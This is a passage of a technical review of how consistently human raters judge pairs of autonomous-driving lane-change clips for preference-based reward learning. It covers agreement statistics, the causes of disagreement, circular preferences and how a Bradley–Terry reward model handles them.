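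Such a scheme should make scores more uniform, but small differences in how raters classify a fault can still change how two paths rank. Suppose the car waits too long before changing lanes in one path and brakes unnecessarily in another. A rater who classifies the delay as a slow reaction scores the paths 8 and 9, so the second ranks higher, while a rater who classifies it as inefficient driving scores both 9, so they tie.

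How often this happens is unknown, because Xu and colleagues do not report how many people scored each scene or how closely their scores matched. Each set also includes a good path and two that may be noticeably worse, which makes high agreement more likely. Agreement on these sets would not carry over to pairs of similar lane changes.

### Three labellers on the same scene

Two recent studies had three people label the same traffic scenes independently, though the labels were not preferences. In *CoLT-Drive* (2026), Tang, Cui and colleagues inserted unusual objects, such as a fallen ladder or a plastic bag, into images of the road ahead. Three reviewers listed every acceptable response to each of 1,768 images. A response combines a speed action, such as slowing down, with a steering action, such as keeping the lane or moving left.

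The three reviewers gave identical lists for 78.5% of the images. For the other 21.5%, at most one of the three pairs of reviewers can have matched, so pairwise agreement on the full list was between 78.5% and 85.7%. Tang and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.825, using a version that treats partly overlapping lists as a smaller disagreement than lists with nothing in common.

| Inserted object | Images without identical lists | Alpha |
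|---|---|---|
| Person or animal | 20.7% | 0.817 |
| Loose object, such as a traffic cone | 18.7% | 0.815 |
| Road hazard, such as a pothole | 35.6% | 0.692 |
| Full blockage, such as a fallen tree | 16.6% | 0.783 |
| Harmless object, such as a plastic bag | 16.3% | 0.771 |

The reviewers disagreed most about road hazards. Tang and colleagues attribute this to real doubt about whether to stay in the lane with caution, steer around the hazard or stop. A rater comparing lane-change clips often faces the same question. In the table, reviewers gave identical lists more often for harmless objects than for people and animals, but alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, is lower for harmless objects. This is probably because most harmless objects call for the same response, so reviewers would often match by chance.

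These values are higher than the estimated kappa of 0.50 for the Reasonable Crowd, but the task was easier because reviewers could list more than one safe action, such as slowing down and steering left. Raters comparing two clips must choose one, so two raters can pick different clips even when they agree that both are acceptable.

In the other study, three people judged interventions by an automatic emergency braking system. Betschinske and Peters ran a simplified system on drone recordings of real traffic and evaluated 250 cases in which it would have braked (*Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, 2025). All three labellers gave the same rating in over two-thirds of the cases, so their pairwise agreement was at least 67%. Betschinske and Peters suggest that some of the disagreement arose because the labellers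 saw the traffic only from above and without context.

### Evidence on lane changes

No published study appears to report pairwise agreement, kappa or alpha for comparisons of lane-change clips, but a few results are relevant to parts of the question.

Finding the lane changes is an early source of trouble. For *DriveDNA* (2026), Wang, Li and Zhou collected 975 hours of everyday driving by 465 people and used simple rules on the vehicle data to detect manoeuvres. Five annotators then reviewed 36,488 possible lane changes on video, confirming 22,322 (61.2%) and rejecting 14,152. The rules were deliberately loose, and on several Ford models they registered errors in lane tracking as sideways movement. Nearly four in ten clips taken unchecked from such a detector would contain no lane change, and raters would have to base their choices on something else.

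The annotators confirmed or rejected a lane change in all but 14 of the 36,488 cases. But the study does not report how often two annotators gave the same answer.

It also includes a smaller check, in which an auditor watched 240 one-minute recordings and judged whether automatic labels for driving behaviour, such as "hard braking" or "close following", were correct. The auditor agreed with 93.0% of the labels, excluding 12 "unsure" answers. Agreement was lowest, at 84.0%, for "large headway", meaning a long time gap to the vehicle ahead. Of 30 such recordings, the auditor accepted the label for 21, rejected it for 4 and was unsure about 5, so acceptance falls to 70% if the unsure answers are included.

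These percentages probably overstate how well people would agree with each other. The auditor checked a proposed answer instead of giving one independently. The recordings came only from the highest and lowest fifths of each measurement, which leaves out the middle cases, where people would have the most trouble. The result for headway still matters here because the distance to the vehicle ahead is much of what raters see in a lane-change clip, and it was hard to decide what counted as "large" even with the measured values beside the video.

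Other comparisons, at the opposite extreme, have a clear winner. In *ReactDrive*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a program that generates video of what would happen if a car carried out a given manoeuvre, such as a lane change to either side. In 623 comparisons, 34 raters saw one of its videos beside one from any of five competing programs. They preferred the ReactDrive video overall 98.1% of the time, and 86.7% of the time when they judged only whether the car had followed the requested manoeuvre.

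The study doesn't give votes for individual pairs, so these percentages set only a lower limit on how often two raters agreed. If the ReactDrive video won 98.1% of the votes on every pair, two raters would agree 0.981² + 0.019² = 96% of the time. If some pairs were more one-sided than others, agreement would be higher. For the question about the manoeuvre, the limit is 77%. The overall figure is high mostly because the contest was uneven, as some competing programs produced distorted vehicles or made a truck appear out of nowhere.

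*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Lane Changing of Autonomous Vehicles*, discussed in the first section, excluded pairs that raters declined to label. This tended to remove the near-ties, on which raters would have disagreed most, before anyone could measure agreement.

### Judging the same situation twice

Within-rater consistency is even less well documented. None of the driving studies above reports how often a rater gave the same answer when shown the same pair twice. The closest result for lane changes comes from a four-person driving simulator experiment in *Learning Personalized Discretionary Lane-Change Initiation for Fully Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020).

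Each person rode in an automated car travelling at 90 km/h and catching up with a car at 80 km/h. The researchers varied the gap ahead from 40 to 80 metres, the gap to a car behind in the next lane from 10 to 60 metres, and that car's speed from 80 to 100 km/h. The automated car either changed lanes or stayed in its lane, and the person gave positive or negative feedback.

To measure consistency, Liu and colleagues compared each person's feedback on the two actions in the same situation. Someone who approves of changing lanes should disapprove of staying in the lane, and vice versa. The four people were consistent in 89%, 86.7%, 78.7% and 44% of situations, compared with the 50% expected from random answers.

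The person who scored 44% may have thought that both actions were fine in many situations, or that neither was, rather than answering at random. Raters can express that view when they judge each action separately, but the test counts it as inconsistent. In a direct comparison, the same person would have faced a near-tie. The other three scores are more encouraging, but they also come from a test of opposite actions, not an exact repeat.

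The study also contains indirect evidence that participants' preferences differed. Models fitted to one person's feedback predicted that person's choices with an average accuracy of 86.1%, compared with 75.7% for models that were not personalised. If everyone had wanted lane changes under the same conditions, personalisation would have improved accuracy very little.

A research team could separate such differences in taste from inconsistent answers by showing each rater a few dozen lane-change pairs twice.

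### What to expect for lane-change pairs

The ranges below are inferences from the evidence above, since no study has measured them for lane changes. They assume screened raters with broadly similar tastes, clear videos, a forced choice and random left–right order.

| Type of pair | Example | Pairwise agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | One car changes lanes smoothly, and the other cuts in and forces a vehicle to brake hard | 85–95% | 0.7–0.9 |
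| Mixed set | Some obvious pairs, some close ones and many in between | 65–80% | 0.3–0.6 |
| Near-tied | Both lane changes are smooth and safe, and begin 45 and 50 metres from the vehicle ahead | 50–60% | 0–0.2 |

The range for obvious pairs comes mainly from the 763 least divided pairs in the Reasonable Crowd, where pairwise agreement is between 82% and 100%. The ReactDrive comparisons fit the upper end of the range. However, a pair can seem obvious to the researcher and still produce only 74% agreement, as in the vote on hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian.

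In the 326 Reasonable Crowd pairs with margins of up to 0.4, which serve as a guide to near-tied pairs, pairwise agreement between raters can't be much above 58%.

The range for mixed sets is based on the Reasonable Crowd's estimated 69% to 82%, but extends lower. Clips from a single competent policy will contain few collisions and many similar lane changes, so they should include fewer easy pairs. Agreement also depends on how the clips differ. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) found that people had very similar preferences about speed and avoiding collisions in a driving simulation, but varied widely in how much they cared about staying centred in the lane and away from the edge of the road. If the clips all show safe lane changes at similar speeds, raters are mostly left to compare lane position.

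The study design often explains published figures outside these ranges. Uni-RLHF, a platform for collecting human feedback, reported 98% agreement after screening, but this was agreement with experts. Metcalf and colleagues found kappas from 0.1 to 0.45 for a simulated walking figure, on pairs they chose because their reward models disagreed about them.

The assumption of similar tastes has the largest effect. In the lane-change study, aggressive raters follow the 40-metre rule about 85% of the time, and conservative raters follow the opposite rule about 90% of the time. If they depart from these rules independently, two aggressive raters agree on 74.5% of the pairs that straddle the line and two conservative raters agree on 82%, but an aggressive and a conservative rater agree on only 22%. In a crowd with equal numbers of both, pairwise agreement would be 50% and kappa would be zero, although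 kappa would be 0.49 among the aggressive raters and 0.64 among the conservative raters.

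## Why raters disagree about the same pair of clips

Agreement statistics measure how much raters disagree but not why, and the right response depends on the reason. A kappa of zero can come from reliable raters with opposite tastes or from people who click at random.

Suppose a car comes up behind a slow lorry. In clip A, it slows and waits for a long gap before moving left. In clip B, it moves left at once, into a short gap in front of a van. Ten raters choose A and four choose B. That split could have at least five causes.

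| Cause | How it could split the vote | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Slip of attention | A rater looks away as the car cuts in, or clicks the wrong side | The same raters also make mistakes on pairs with an obvious answer |
| Near-tie | The time saved in B seems worth about as much as the extra room in A | Raters reverse their own answers, and agree once the gap in B is made much shorter |
| Something the clip doesn't show | Raters can't see how hard the van had to brake, so they guess | Show half of the raters the van's speed, and see whether their votes differ |
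| Different tastes, or different readings of the question | Some raters like to get past lorries quickly, or take "better" to mean "faster" | Raters repeat their own answers. If a new wording changes the votes, the question was part of the cause |
| Different beliefs about the driver being trained | Some raters doubt that the car could repeat B safely | Tell half of the raters that an expert will be driving, and see whether their votes differ |

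Showing raters the same pair twice narrows down the possible causes of disagreement. Slips and near-ties make a rater's own answers change between viewings. Differences in taste, interpretation or belief mostly lead to disagreement between raters, even when each gives the same answer both times. Missing information can cause either pattern, depending on whether a rater guesses the same way each time.

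### Slips and near-ties

Obvious pairs are a good check on attention because anyone who watched both clips should get them right. On the three most one-sided pairs that Helou and colleagues print, only 1 of 62 votes went against the majority. A rater who clicks at random picks the majority's clip half the time, so this rate would correspond to about 3% of answers being random. However, those raters had already passed a test of easy pairs, and three hand-picked examples are a small sample.

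A habit of favouring one side of the screen is harder to catch. Counting left and right clicks exposes a rater who always picks the same side, but it easily misses one who judges most pairs properly and only sometimes falls back on a favourite side. The statistical model in *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (2016) gives each rater a personal ranking and a separate bias towards the left or right. One of the paper's datasets has 14,011 answers from 94 people about which of two photographed people is older.

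Near-ties are common in driving data. Song and colleagues discarded the most ambiguous test pairs from their dataset, but *DriveJudge* (2026) reports that many pairs still had no clear winner. In one example, a path drifts right within its lane to keep away from a barrier. In another, a path crosses a double yellow line to get around a stopped truck. The *DriveJudge* team removed such pairs by hand because a forced choice between two reasonable paths adds noise.

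This kind of filtering depends on which pairs the reviewer considers ties. A reviewer who is indifferent between crossing the double yellow line and waiting behind the truck would remove the pair, even if every rater had a firm preference, half for crossing and half for waiting.

### What the clip leaves out

Helou and colleagues point out that comfort and speed are hard to judge from a simulation. A lane change that looks brisk on screen might throw a passenger sideways. Raters have to guess how the ride would feel, so they may disagree about clips they would have judged the same way from the passenger seat.

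One can test for this by giving the missing information to a random subset of raters. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using short paths of a delivery vehicle on a grid. All participants first learned the same scoring rule. When they compared paths, 39 also saw how many points each path had earned, 43 also saw how far each path's choices fell short of the best possible ones, and a control group of 42 saw only the paths. Nobody told the participants to use the numbers, but in both groups that saw numbers, the answers followed the displayed number more closely than the control group's answers did (p < 0.01).

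The result also suggests a problem with the test. Displaying a number may give raters information they couldn't see in the clip, or it may change what they judge by. If showing a speedometer beside each driving clip raised agreement, that might be because everyone had started judging by speed.

Helou and colleagues recommend that raters in future studies comment on each choice. A remark such as "I think it touched the van" would identify the problem without changing what raters see.

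### Taste in driving style

Even raters with complete information can disagree because they prefer different driving styles. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) varied the preferred lane, lane changes, speed, acceleration and following distance in a simulated highway experiment. Two raters could prefer the same speed but different following distances.

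If people want a car to drive as they do, researchers could group raters by their driving records. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested whether people have this preference in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, a study of 15 students. Each student drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. In a later session, they rode as passengers through some of the same situations, including lane changes around a slow car, and rated four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that the students wouldn't recognise their own driving.

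On average, participants preferred a more defensive driving style than their own (p = 0.012). They tended to prefer the style they thought was theirs, with a correlation of 0.86 between the defensiveness of their preferred and perceived styles. But they were poor at recognising their own style. The correlation between perceived and actual style was only 0.40, and in each situation between 46% and 67% of participants failed to identify their own driving. One participant, watching a recording of their own driving, said the car had left more room than they would have.

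The p-value overstates the evidence because the test treats about 60 choices by 15 people as independent. The preference for more defensive driving was significant in only two of the four situations, and in one of the lane-change situations people on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own.

Later papers report mixed results on whether people prefer their own driving style. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), most participants preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic, and they generally rated their own style lower. *MAVERIC* (2023) cites earlier work in which people preferred defensive driving, aggressive drivers even more so. But *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (2024) cites several studies in which drivers preferred a style like their own. The finding by Basu and colleagues might reconcile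 some of these results, since people who want the style they believe is theirs could seem to prefer or reject their own style, depending on how a study measures it.

In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation*, drivers preferred an automated system that changed lanes quite differently from how they did. But the system also spared them from intervening, which may be why they preferred it.

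Driving records and questionnaires are therefore unreliable ways to sort raters by taste, and the raters' choices between clips are better evidence. Separate models for conservative and aggressive raters, as in the lane-change study, could still mix tastes if the raters were sorted by how they describe their own driving.

Raters' preferences also depend on the traffic situation. *ScenicRules* (2026) compares a ranked list of driving rules with the preferences in the Reasonable Crowd dataset and finds a mismatch on about 20% of pairs. It attributes much of the mismatch to variation in human judgement. But the match improved when the researchers reordered the rules for each traffic situation, so some of the mismatch probably came from using one order everywhere. Part of the improvement may be overfitting, because a more adjustable list usually fits better.

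### What the question asks

Raters with identical tastes can still disagree if they interpret the question differently. Suppose the car in clip B gets into the short gap without trouble. A rater judging the outcome may prefer B because the car got past the lorry, while one judging the decision may prefer A because taking the short gap could have led to a crash. Helou and colleagues asked which video showed "more reasonable" driving, which allows both interpretations. Asking which was "safer" or "which car would you rather ride in?" would probably produce different votes again.

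Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the effect of question wording alone. They randomly assigned nine participants to each of three questions about the same pairs of delivery paths. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" made answers depend more on the points earned (p < 0.05). Asking which reflected "better decision-making" moved answers slightly in the intended direction, but the change was not statistically significant.

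In a follow-up with ten people per wording, the vehicle could enter tunnels that sent it to a random place. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was supposed to make people consider where the vehicle ended up. Its only significant effect was to make them judge the quality of the decisions. The groups and effects were small, but everyone had learned the same scoring rule, so differences in taste are unlikely to explain the effects.

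Showing raters the same pair twice doesn't reveal whether they interpret the question as the researcher intended. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently even if the researcher meant something else. The same is true of someone who always takes "reasonable" to mean "legal".

### Two tastes in one reward model

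Suppose 60% of raters always prefer the clip in which the car changes lanes into a longer gap, and 40% always prefer the shorter one. If everyone labels one such pair, the Bradley–Terry model fits best with a reward gap of

log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41.

Every rater in this crowd is perfectly consistent, so none fits this description of a person who mildly prefers longer gaps and would choose the shorter one 40% of the time.

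The fitted reward predicts the labels only slightly better than a reward model that treats the clips as equal, with an average loss of 0.67 per label compared with 0.69. Separate reward models for the two groups could bring the loss close to zero.

The two groups can't be detected if each rater labels only one pair once, but they can be with several related pairs. Suppose a third clip has a medium gap and both groups apply their rule to it as well. The clip with the longer gap then gets 60% of the votes in all three pairs. If the raters instead shared one reward function and were merely unsure, with a reward difference of 0.41 between neighbouring clips, the difference between the clips with the longest and shortest gaps would be about 0.8, and 69% of raters would choose the longest.

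If the majority stays the same size while the clips become more different, that is therefore a sign that raters have different tastes. A single Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce this pattern. When the three pairs have equal numbers of labels, its best fit predicts majorities of 57% for neighbouring clips and 63% for the longest against the shortest.

### Beliefs about the car in training

Raters who know that their answers will train a car may think about what that car would do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one clip shows a car staying behind a slow vehicle on a single-lane road, and the other shows it legally overtaking and getting further in the same time. The overtaking clip looks better to a rater who trusts the trained car to return to its lane without swerving, and worse to one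 who doesn't.

A proposed variant of the Bradley–Terry model includes the rater's belief about how the car would drive. It replaces the reward for each action with the action's "advantage", which is how much better the car would do by taking that action and then driving as the rater imagines, compared with driving that way from the start.

Two raters who want the same things can watch the same successful overtake and disagree about it because they estimate the chance of failure differently. Suppose both value a successful overtake at 1, a failed one at −1, and staying behind at 0. A rater who thinks the car would fail 10% of the time values overtaking at 0.8 and chooses it 69% of the time, while a rater who expects it to fail 60% of the time values overtaking at −0.2 and chooses it 45% of the time.

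Dandekar and colleagues tested whether beliefs affect real labels by randomly assigning 259 people to three groups. One group first watched a video of a car that obeyed traffic laws, avoided obstacles and overtook successfully. Another watched a car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. The third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips from the CARLA driving simulator. All the clips showed legal driving, and each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one on the same route. Participants reported how strongly they preferred a clip, how confident they were, and why.

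Two attention checks paired normal driving with a crash into a guardrail or with running a red light. After these and other quality checks, 146 participants remained. The researchers randomly removed eight more to make the groups equal, which left 138 participants, 46 in each group. For each person, they averaged only the answers given with extremely high confidence.

Participants who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the competent car (p = 0.015). The researchers call the effect small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash is roughly twice as likely to have the more cautious average as the less cautious one, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video (p = 0.229 for the crash and 0.847 for the competent car). The study therefore shows that two very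 different videos can lead raters to different preferences, but it doesn't show how much ordinary raters' beliefs differ.

The restriction to very confident answers is also a concern. Dandekar and colleagues argue that low confidence on online platforms often reflects rushed or careless work. But it can also reflect a difficult choice, and the videos may have changed how confident people felt. If so, the two groups' remaining answers could cover different kinds of pairs.

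The crash might also have made people more cautious in general, without changing their opinion of this car. To check, the researchers asked participants what skills the car still needed to learn and had GPT-4 rate the safety sentiment of the replies. The scores were lower after the crash video, which supports the explanation that people's opinion of the car changed but doesn't exclude a general increase in caution. A group that watched an unrelated human driver crash would help distinguish the two explanations.

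Raters aren't necessarily wrong to take the car's limits into account. In a separate simulation, Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid with dangerous cliffs. They varied how often the agent moved at random and how often a simulated rater believed it did. An accurate belief gave the best result at three of the four rates of random movement they tried.

### Answers with no preference behind them

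All five causes assume that a rater has some preference to express. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters often have none. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random over time. People often answer out of politeness or to avoid appearing ignorant, and some form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

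Their own evidence comes from people rating chatbot conversations. They found 44 cases in which someone rated an identical exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 of these as reflecting no real preference and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Because the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, the figures don't show how common such answers are overall.

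The best reply is that an unstable preference can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that can be measured, and that training on it can be reasonable. The Bradley–Terry model would give that person a reward gap of log 3, or about 1.1. The reply also applies to a rater with no preference, as long as they answer at random, because their labels would split evenly over many showings and the model would correctly treat the two clips as equal to them.

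Answers from raters who have no preference can mislead the model if they lean in one direction. A rater with no opinion about two lane changes might always pick the brighter video, and the model would treat this as a preference about driving. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average than the other half. Part of this difference may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent. Choices between two clips don't have that limitation, so the finding may not apply to them.

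Most people probably have an opinion about whether a car should cut in front of a van. They are less likely to have one about two smooth, safe lane changes begun 45 and 50 metres behind another vehicle. Raters may reverse their answers on such a pair because they find the clips almost equally good, or because they have no preference about distance. Comparing 45 metres with 90 can show which explanation is right, because a rater who cares about distance should start to answer consistently, while one who doesn't will keep reversing their answers.

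## Circular judgements and what a single score does with them

Some contradictions appear only when a rater compares three clips. Suppose a rater prefers clip A to clip B, B to C, and C to A. These answers form a circular triad. They violate transitivity, which requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Each answer may be sensible on its own, and the rater might repeat all three next week. But no reward model can reproduce all three, because A would need a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A.

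### Degrees of transitivity

Raters don't always repeat their answers, so a test of transitivity has to use probabilities. Suppose raters choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. The three common versions of transitivity each set a different minimum for how often they should choose A over C.

| Version | Minimum share choosing A over C | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | One half | 50% |
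| Moderate stochastic transitivity | The smaller of the other two shares | 60% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | The larger of the other two shares | 70% |

The Bradley–Terry model meets all three conditions and is stricter, because it predicts a specific win rate. It adds the two reward gaps, 0.85 and 0.41, and predicts that A beats C 78% of the time.

Real judgements can violate strong transitivity without being circular. For example, two recordings of the same lane change might differ only in that one has a slight jerk. Because that is the only difference, the smooth one might win 95% of the votes. Against a lane change in a quite different style, the jerky one might win 50% and the smooth one 53%. These results satisfy weak and moderate transitivity, but strong transitivity and the Bradley–Terry model both require the smooth one to win at least 95% of the votes against the lane change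 in the different style.

### Counting circular triads

In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a way to count circular triads without checking every set of three. One rater compares every pair among n clips, with no ties. In a triad that isn't circular, one clip beats both of the others. A clip with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triads, one for each pair of clips it has beaten, so

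circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all clips.

Suppose a rater compares every pair of five lane-change clips, and the clips win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 of their comparisons. Five clips form 10 triads. A clip with w wins beats both other clips in w(w − 1)/2 triads, so 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 8 triads are consistent and the other 2 are circular. The maximum number of circular triads for n clips is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even, which gives 5 here. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistence is 1 minus the number of circular triads divided by this maximum, or 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

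With five clips, a coefficient of 0.6 is hardly better than guessing. It corresponds to two circular triads, and a rater who tosses a coin produces 2.5 on average and two or fewer 47% of the time. The same rater gets a perfect coefficient of 1 12% of the time. With 15 clips, coin-tossing gives an average coefficient of only 0.19, so the test is much more informative, but it requires 105 comparisons. According to the software documentation for *circular function*, which runs this test, the usual chi-square approximation may be wrong for fewer than eight items.

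The count of circular triads is also a poor measure of how far a rater is from a consistent ranking. In the five-clip example, suppose A beats every other clip, B beats C and D, C beats D and E, D beats E, and E beats B. Both circular triads include E's win over B, so if the rater clicked the wrong side in that comparison, correcting that one label removes them both.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober give a more extreme case in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). Someone compares 102 items numbered 0 to 101 and prefers the higher number in every pair but one. Preferring 0 to 2 creates one circular triad, while preferring 0 to 101 creates 100.

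### Cycles without circular preferences

Comparing three clips in pairs has eight possible sets of answers, two of them circular. If the clips are equally good and the rater picks at random, a cycle appears a quarter of the time.

Circular judgements also appear when the clips clearly differ in quality. If clips A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, then under the Bradley–Terry model the rater chooses A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and C over A 12% of the time. All three choices occur together in 6.4% of cases, and the reverse cycle is equally common, so 13% of triads are circular. If the rewards are 4, 2 and 0 instead, 3% are circular.

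Showing each pair twice gives a rough estimate of how many cycles to expect from error alone. Suppose a rater has a consistent ranking but gives the wrong answer with probability e on every pair. The chance of reversing an answer on the second showing is 2e(1 − e), and the chance that three clips form a cycle is half that, e(1 − e). If raters reverse 20% of their answers, about 10% of triads should be circular even if no rater has circular preferences.

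If a rater's cycles run mostly in one direction, that is evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts equal numbers in both directions, but it doesn't show whether the rater's preferences are transitive. For example, a rater who has a fixed ranking of A, B, C and misjudges 10% of all pairs produces the cycle A over B over C over A in 8.1% of triads and the reverse in 0.9%.

### A rater who ignores small differences

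Some cycles do come from the way a person decides. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes a rule called a lexicographic semiorder. The person chooses on the more important attribute unless the options differ by less than a threshold, in which case they choose on a second attribute.

Suppose a rater cares most about the length of the gap that the car moves into, but can't see differences of 10 metres or less on a screen. The rater picks the clip with the longer gap if the gaps differ by more than 10 metres, and otherwise picks the clip with the faster car.

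| Clip | Gap | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 m | 110 km/h |
| B | 30 m | 100 km/h |
| C | 40 m | 90 km/h |

The gaps in A and B differ by 10 metres, so the rater chooses A for its speed. The rater chooses B over C for the same reason. But the gaps in A and C differ by 20 metres, so the rater chooses C over A for its gap. The rater would give these answers every time.

Tversky noted that the rule is especially attractive when people can't judge the main attribute precisely, as is often the case with distances on video. It also resembles some formal rules for automated driving. The "rulebook" tested by Helou and colleagues compares two drives by the most important rule each one breaks, and then by how badly. If any two rules can be ranked by importance, this produces no cycles. Adding a tolerance for small differences in clearance would make cycles possible.

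### A majority of consistent raters

The combined judgements of a group can also be circular even when no individual rater's judgements are. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem for elections in 1785. Suppose three raters compare three clips of a car behind a slow lorry. In the first clip the car waits for a long gap and overtakes, in the second it overtakes at once, and in the third it stays behind.

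| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to get past, preferably safely | Wait, then overtake | Overtake at once | Stay behind |
| Dislikes hesitation | Overtake at once | Stay behind | Wait, then overtake |
| Wants to avoid risk | Stay behind | Wait, then overtake | Overtake at once |

Two of the three raters prefer waiting to overtaking at once, two prefer overtaking at once to staying behind, and two prefer staying behind to waiting, so each clip loses to one of the others by two votes to one.

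Cycles like this require some variety in what people care about. If three raters each ranked the three clips at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings would produce a cycle. If the clips differed only in the length of the gap, and each rater liked a clip less the further its gap was from their favourite length, an odd number of raters could never produce a majority cycle.

A single rater can also make circular judgements, with attributes in place of voters. This can happen when the rater compares clips on gap, speed and smoothness and picks the one that wins on two of the three. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, used gambles built on this principle, each with three equally likely prizes. The gamble (15, 15, 3) beats (10, 10, 10) on two prizes, (10, 10, 10) beats (27, 5, 5) on two, and (27, 5, 5) beats (15, 15, 3) on two.

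### Are people's preferences really circular?

Tversky tested the threshold rule with five gambles. From the first to the last, the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. A spinner showed the chances as a coloured area, which made small differences hard to read. Tversky selected eight of 18 students who looked likely to be intransitive and asked them to choose between each pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. Six of the eight made majority choices that violated weak transitivity. The first participant chose the higher prize at least 75% of the time for each pair of neighbouring gambles, but chose the better odds 85% of the time between the first and last gambles. Another participant described the threshold rule almost exactly in an interview, and doubted that it could lead to circular choices.

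The predicted pattern depended on the spacing of the gambles. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 showed it with the original set, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the differences in probability between gambles.

Regenwetter and colleagues object that such results don't prove intransitive preferences. They give the example of a professor who meets a student at whichever of three places is closest to that day's classroom. Over many weeks, as the classroom changes, the professor chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. On any given day, though, the professor has a consistent ranking. A driving rater who thinks about safety in one comparison and progress in the next could produce the same figures, as the three raters in the lorry example do together.

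They propose a different test. If every answer comes from some transitive ranking, whichever one it is that day, then

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2,

because a transitive ranking can satisfy at most two of the three. This is the triangle inequality. It allows cycles with majorities of two thirds, but not cycles in which every majority is larger. It can also expose a problem where there is no cycle at all. If someone chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, changing rankings can't explain why they choose A over C only 70% of the time. The minimum is 80%.

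By this test, only one of Tversky's eight participants was significantly intransitive. Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled answers from many people and found four significant violations, no more than chance would produce. They then ran a new experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Two of the resulting 54 data sets violated the inequality significantly, and both came from the same person. Those two had 29 and 46 circular triads out of a possible 100, but twelve of the data sets without a significant violation also had more than 29.

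But satisfying the triangle inequality doesn't prove that preferences are transitive. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011), an imaginary person answers all three questions in each of 100 rounds. The answers form one cycle in 66 rounds and the reverse cycle in the other 34. Every round is circular, yet the three shares are 0.66 each and add up to 1.98, which satisfies the inequality. A second imaginary person, who has a transitive ranking in every round, produces almost the same shares. Telling the two people apart requires the full set of answers from each round.

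Other replies use different statistics or additional data. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed Tversky's experiment and four replications. For 41 of 116 participants (35%), the data strongly supported a model that breaks weak transitivity. The 116 include 26 people whom the original researchers had screened out and whose later choices are unknown, all counted as transitive. The corresponding figure for the triangle inequality was 23%. For 31 of the 41, the best explanation was that they weighed the difference in odds against the difference in prizes. A strict threshold was the best explanation for only four.

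Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, looked at how long people took to answer. Close decisions tend to be slow and error-prone, so a cycle caused by error should usually include a slow answer. In two sets of gambling data, 54% and 90% of the violations of weak transitivity consisted entirely of decisions that were fast for the person making them. This comparison only illustrates their full method, with which they also found circular preferences that they argue no transitive model with random error can explain.

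The lowest estimate of circular preferences comes from Birnbaum's 2023 experiment, in which 220 people answered each question four times. After correction for error, about 3% of their preferences were circular.

Together, these results make it likely that some people have circular preferences, at least when researchers design the options to produce them. Neither the 3% nor the 35% figure can be applied to driving clips. Lane changes, like Tversky's gambles, involve trade-offs between several attributes that are hard to judge exactly, but researchers rarely choose clips with evenly spaced gaps and speeds.

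### What a single score does with a cycle

If raters always choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and each pair has the same number of labels, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives the three clips equal rewards. It predicts a 50% chance for each choice, with a loss of 0.69 per label, the same as if the labels had been chosen by coin toss. A rater with a clear rule therefore produces the same reward model as a rater with no preference. The group of raters in the lorry example also produces this model, although none of them is indifferent between any two clips.

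Equal rewards are fairly harmless, but they depend on each pair having the same number of labels. The next table shows how the rewards for the threshold rater's three clips change when some pairs appear more often than others. The rater never chooses A over C.

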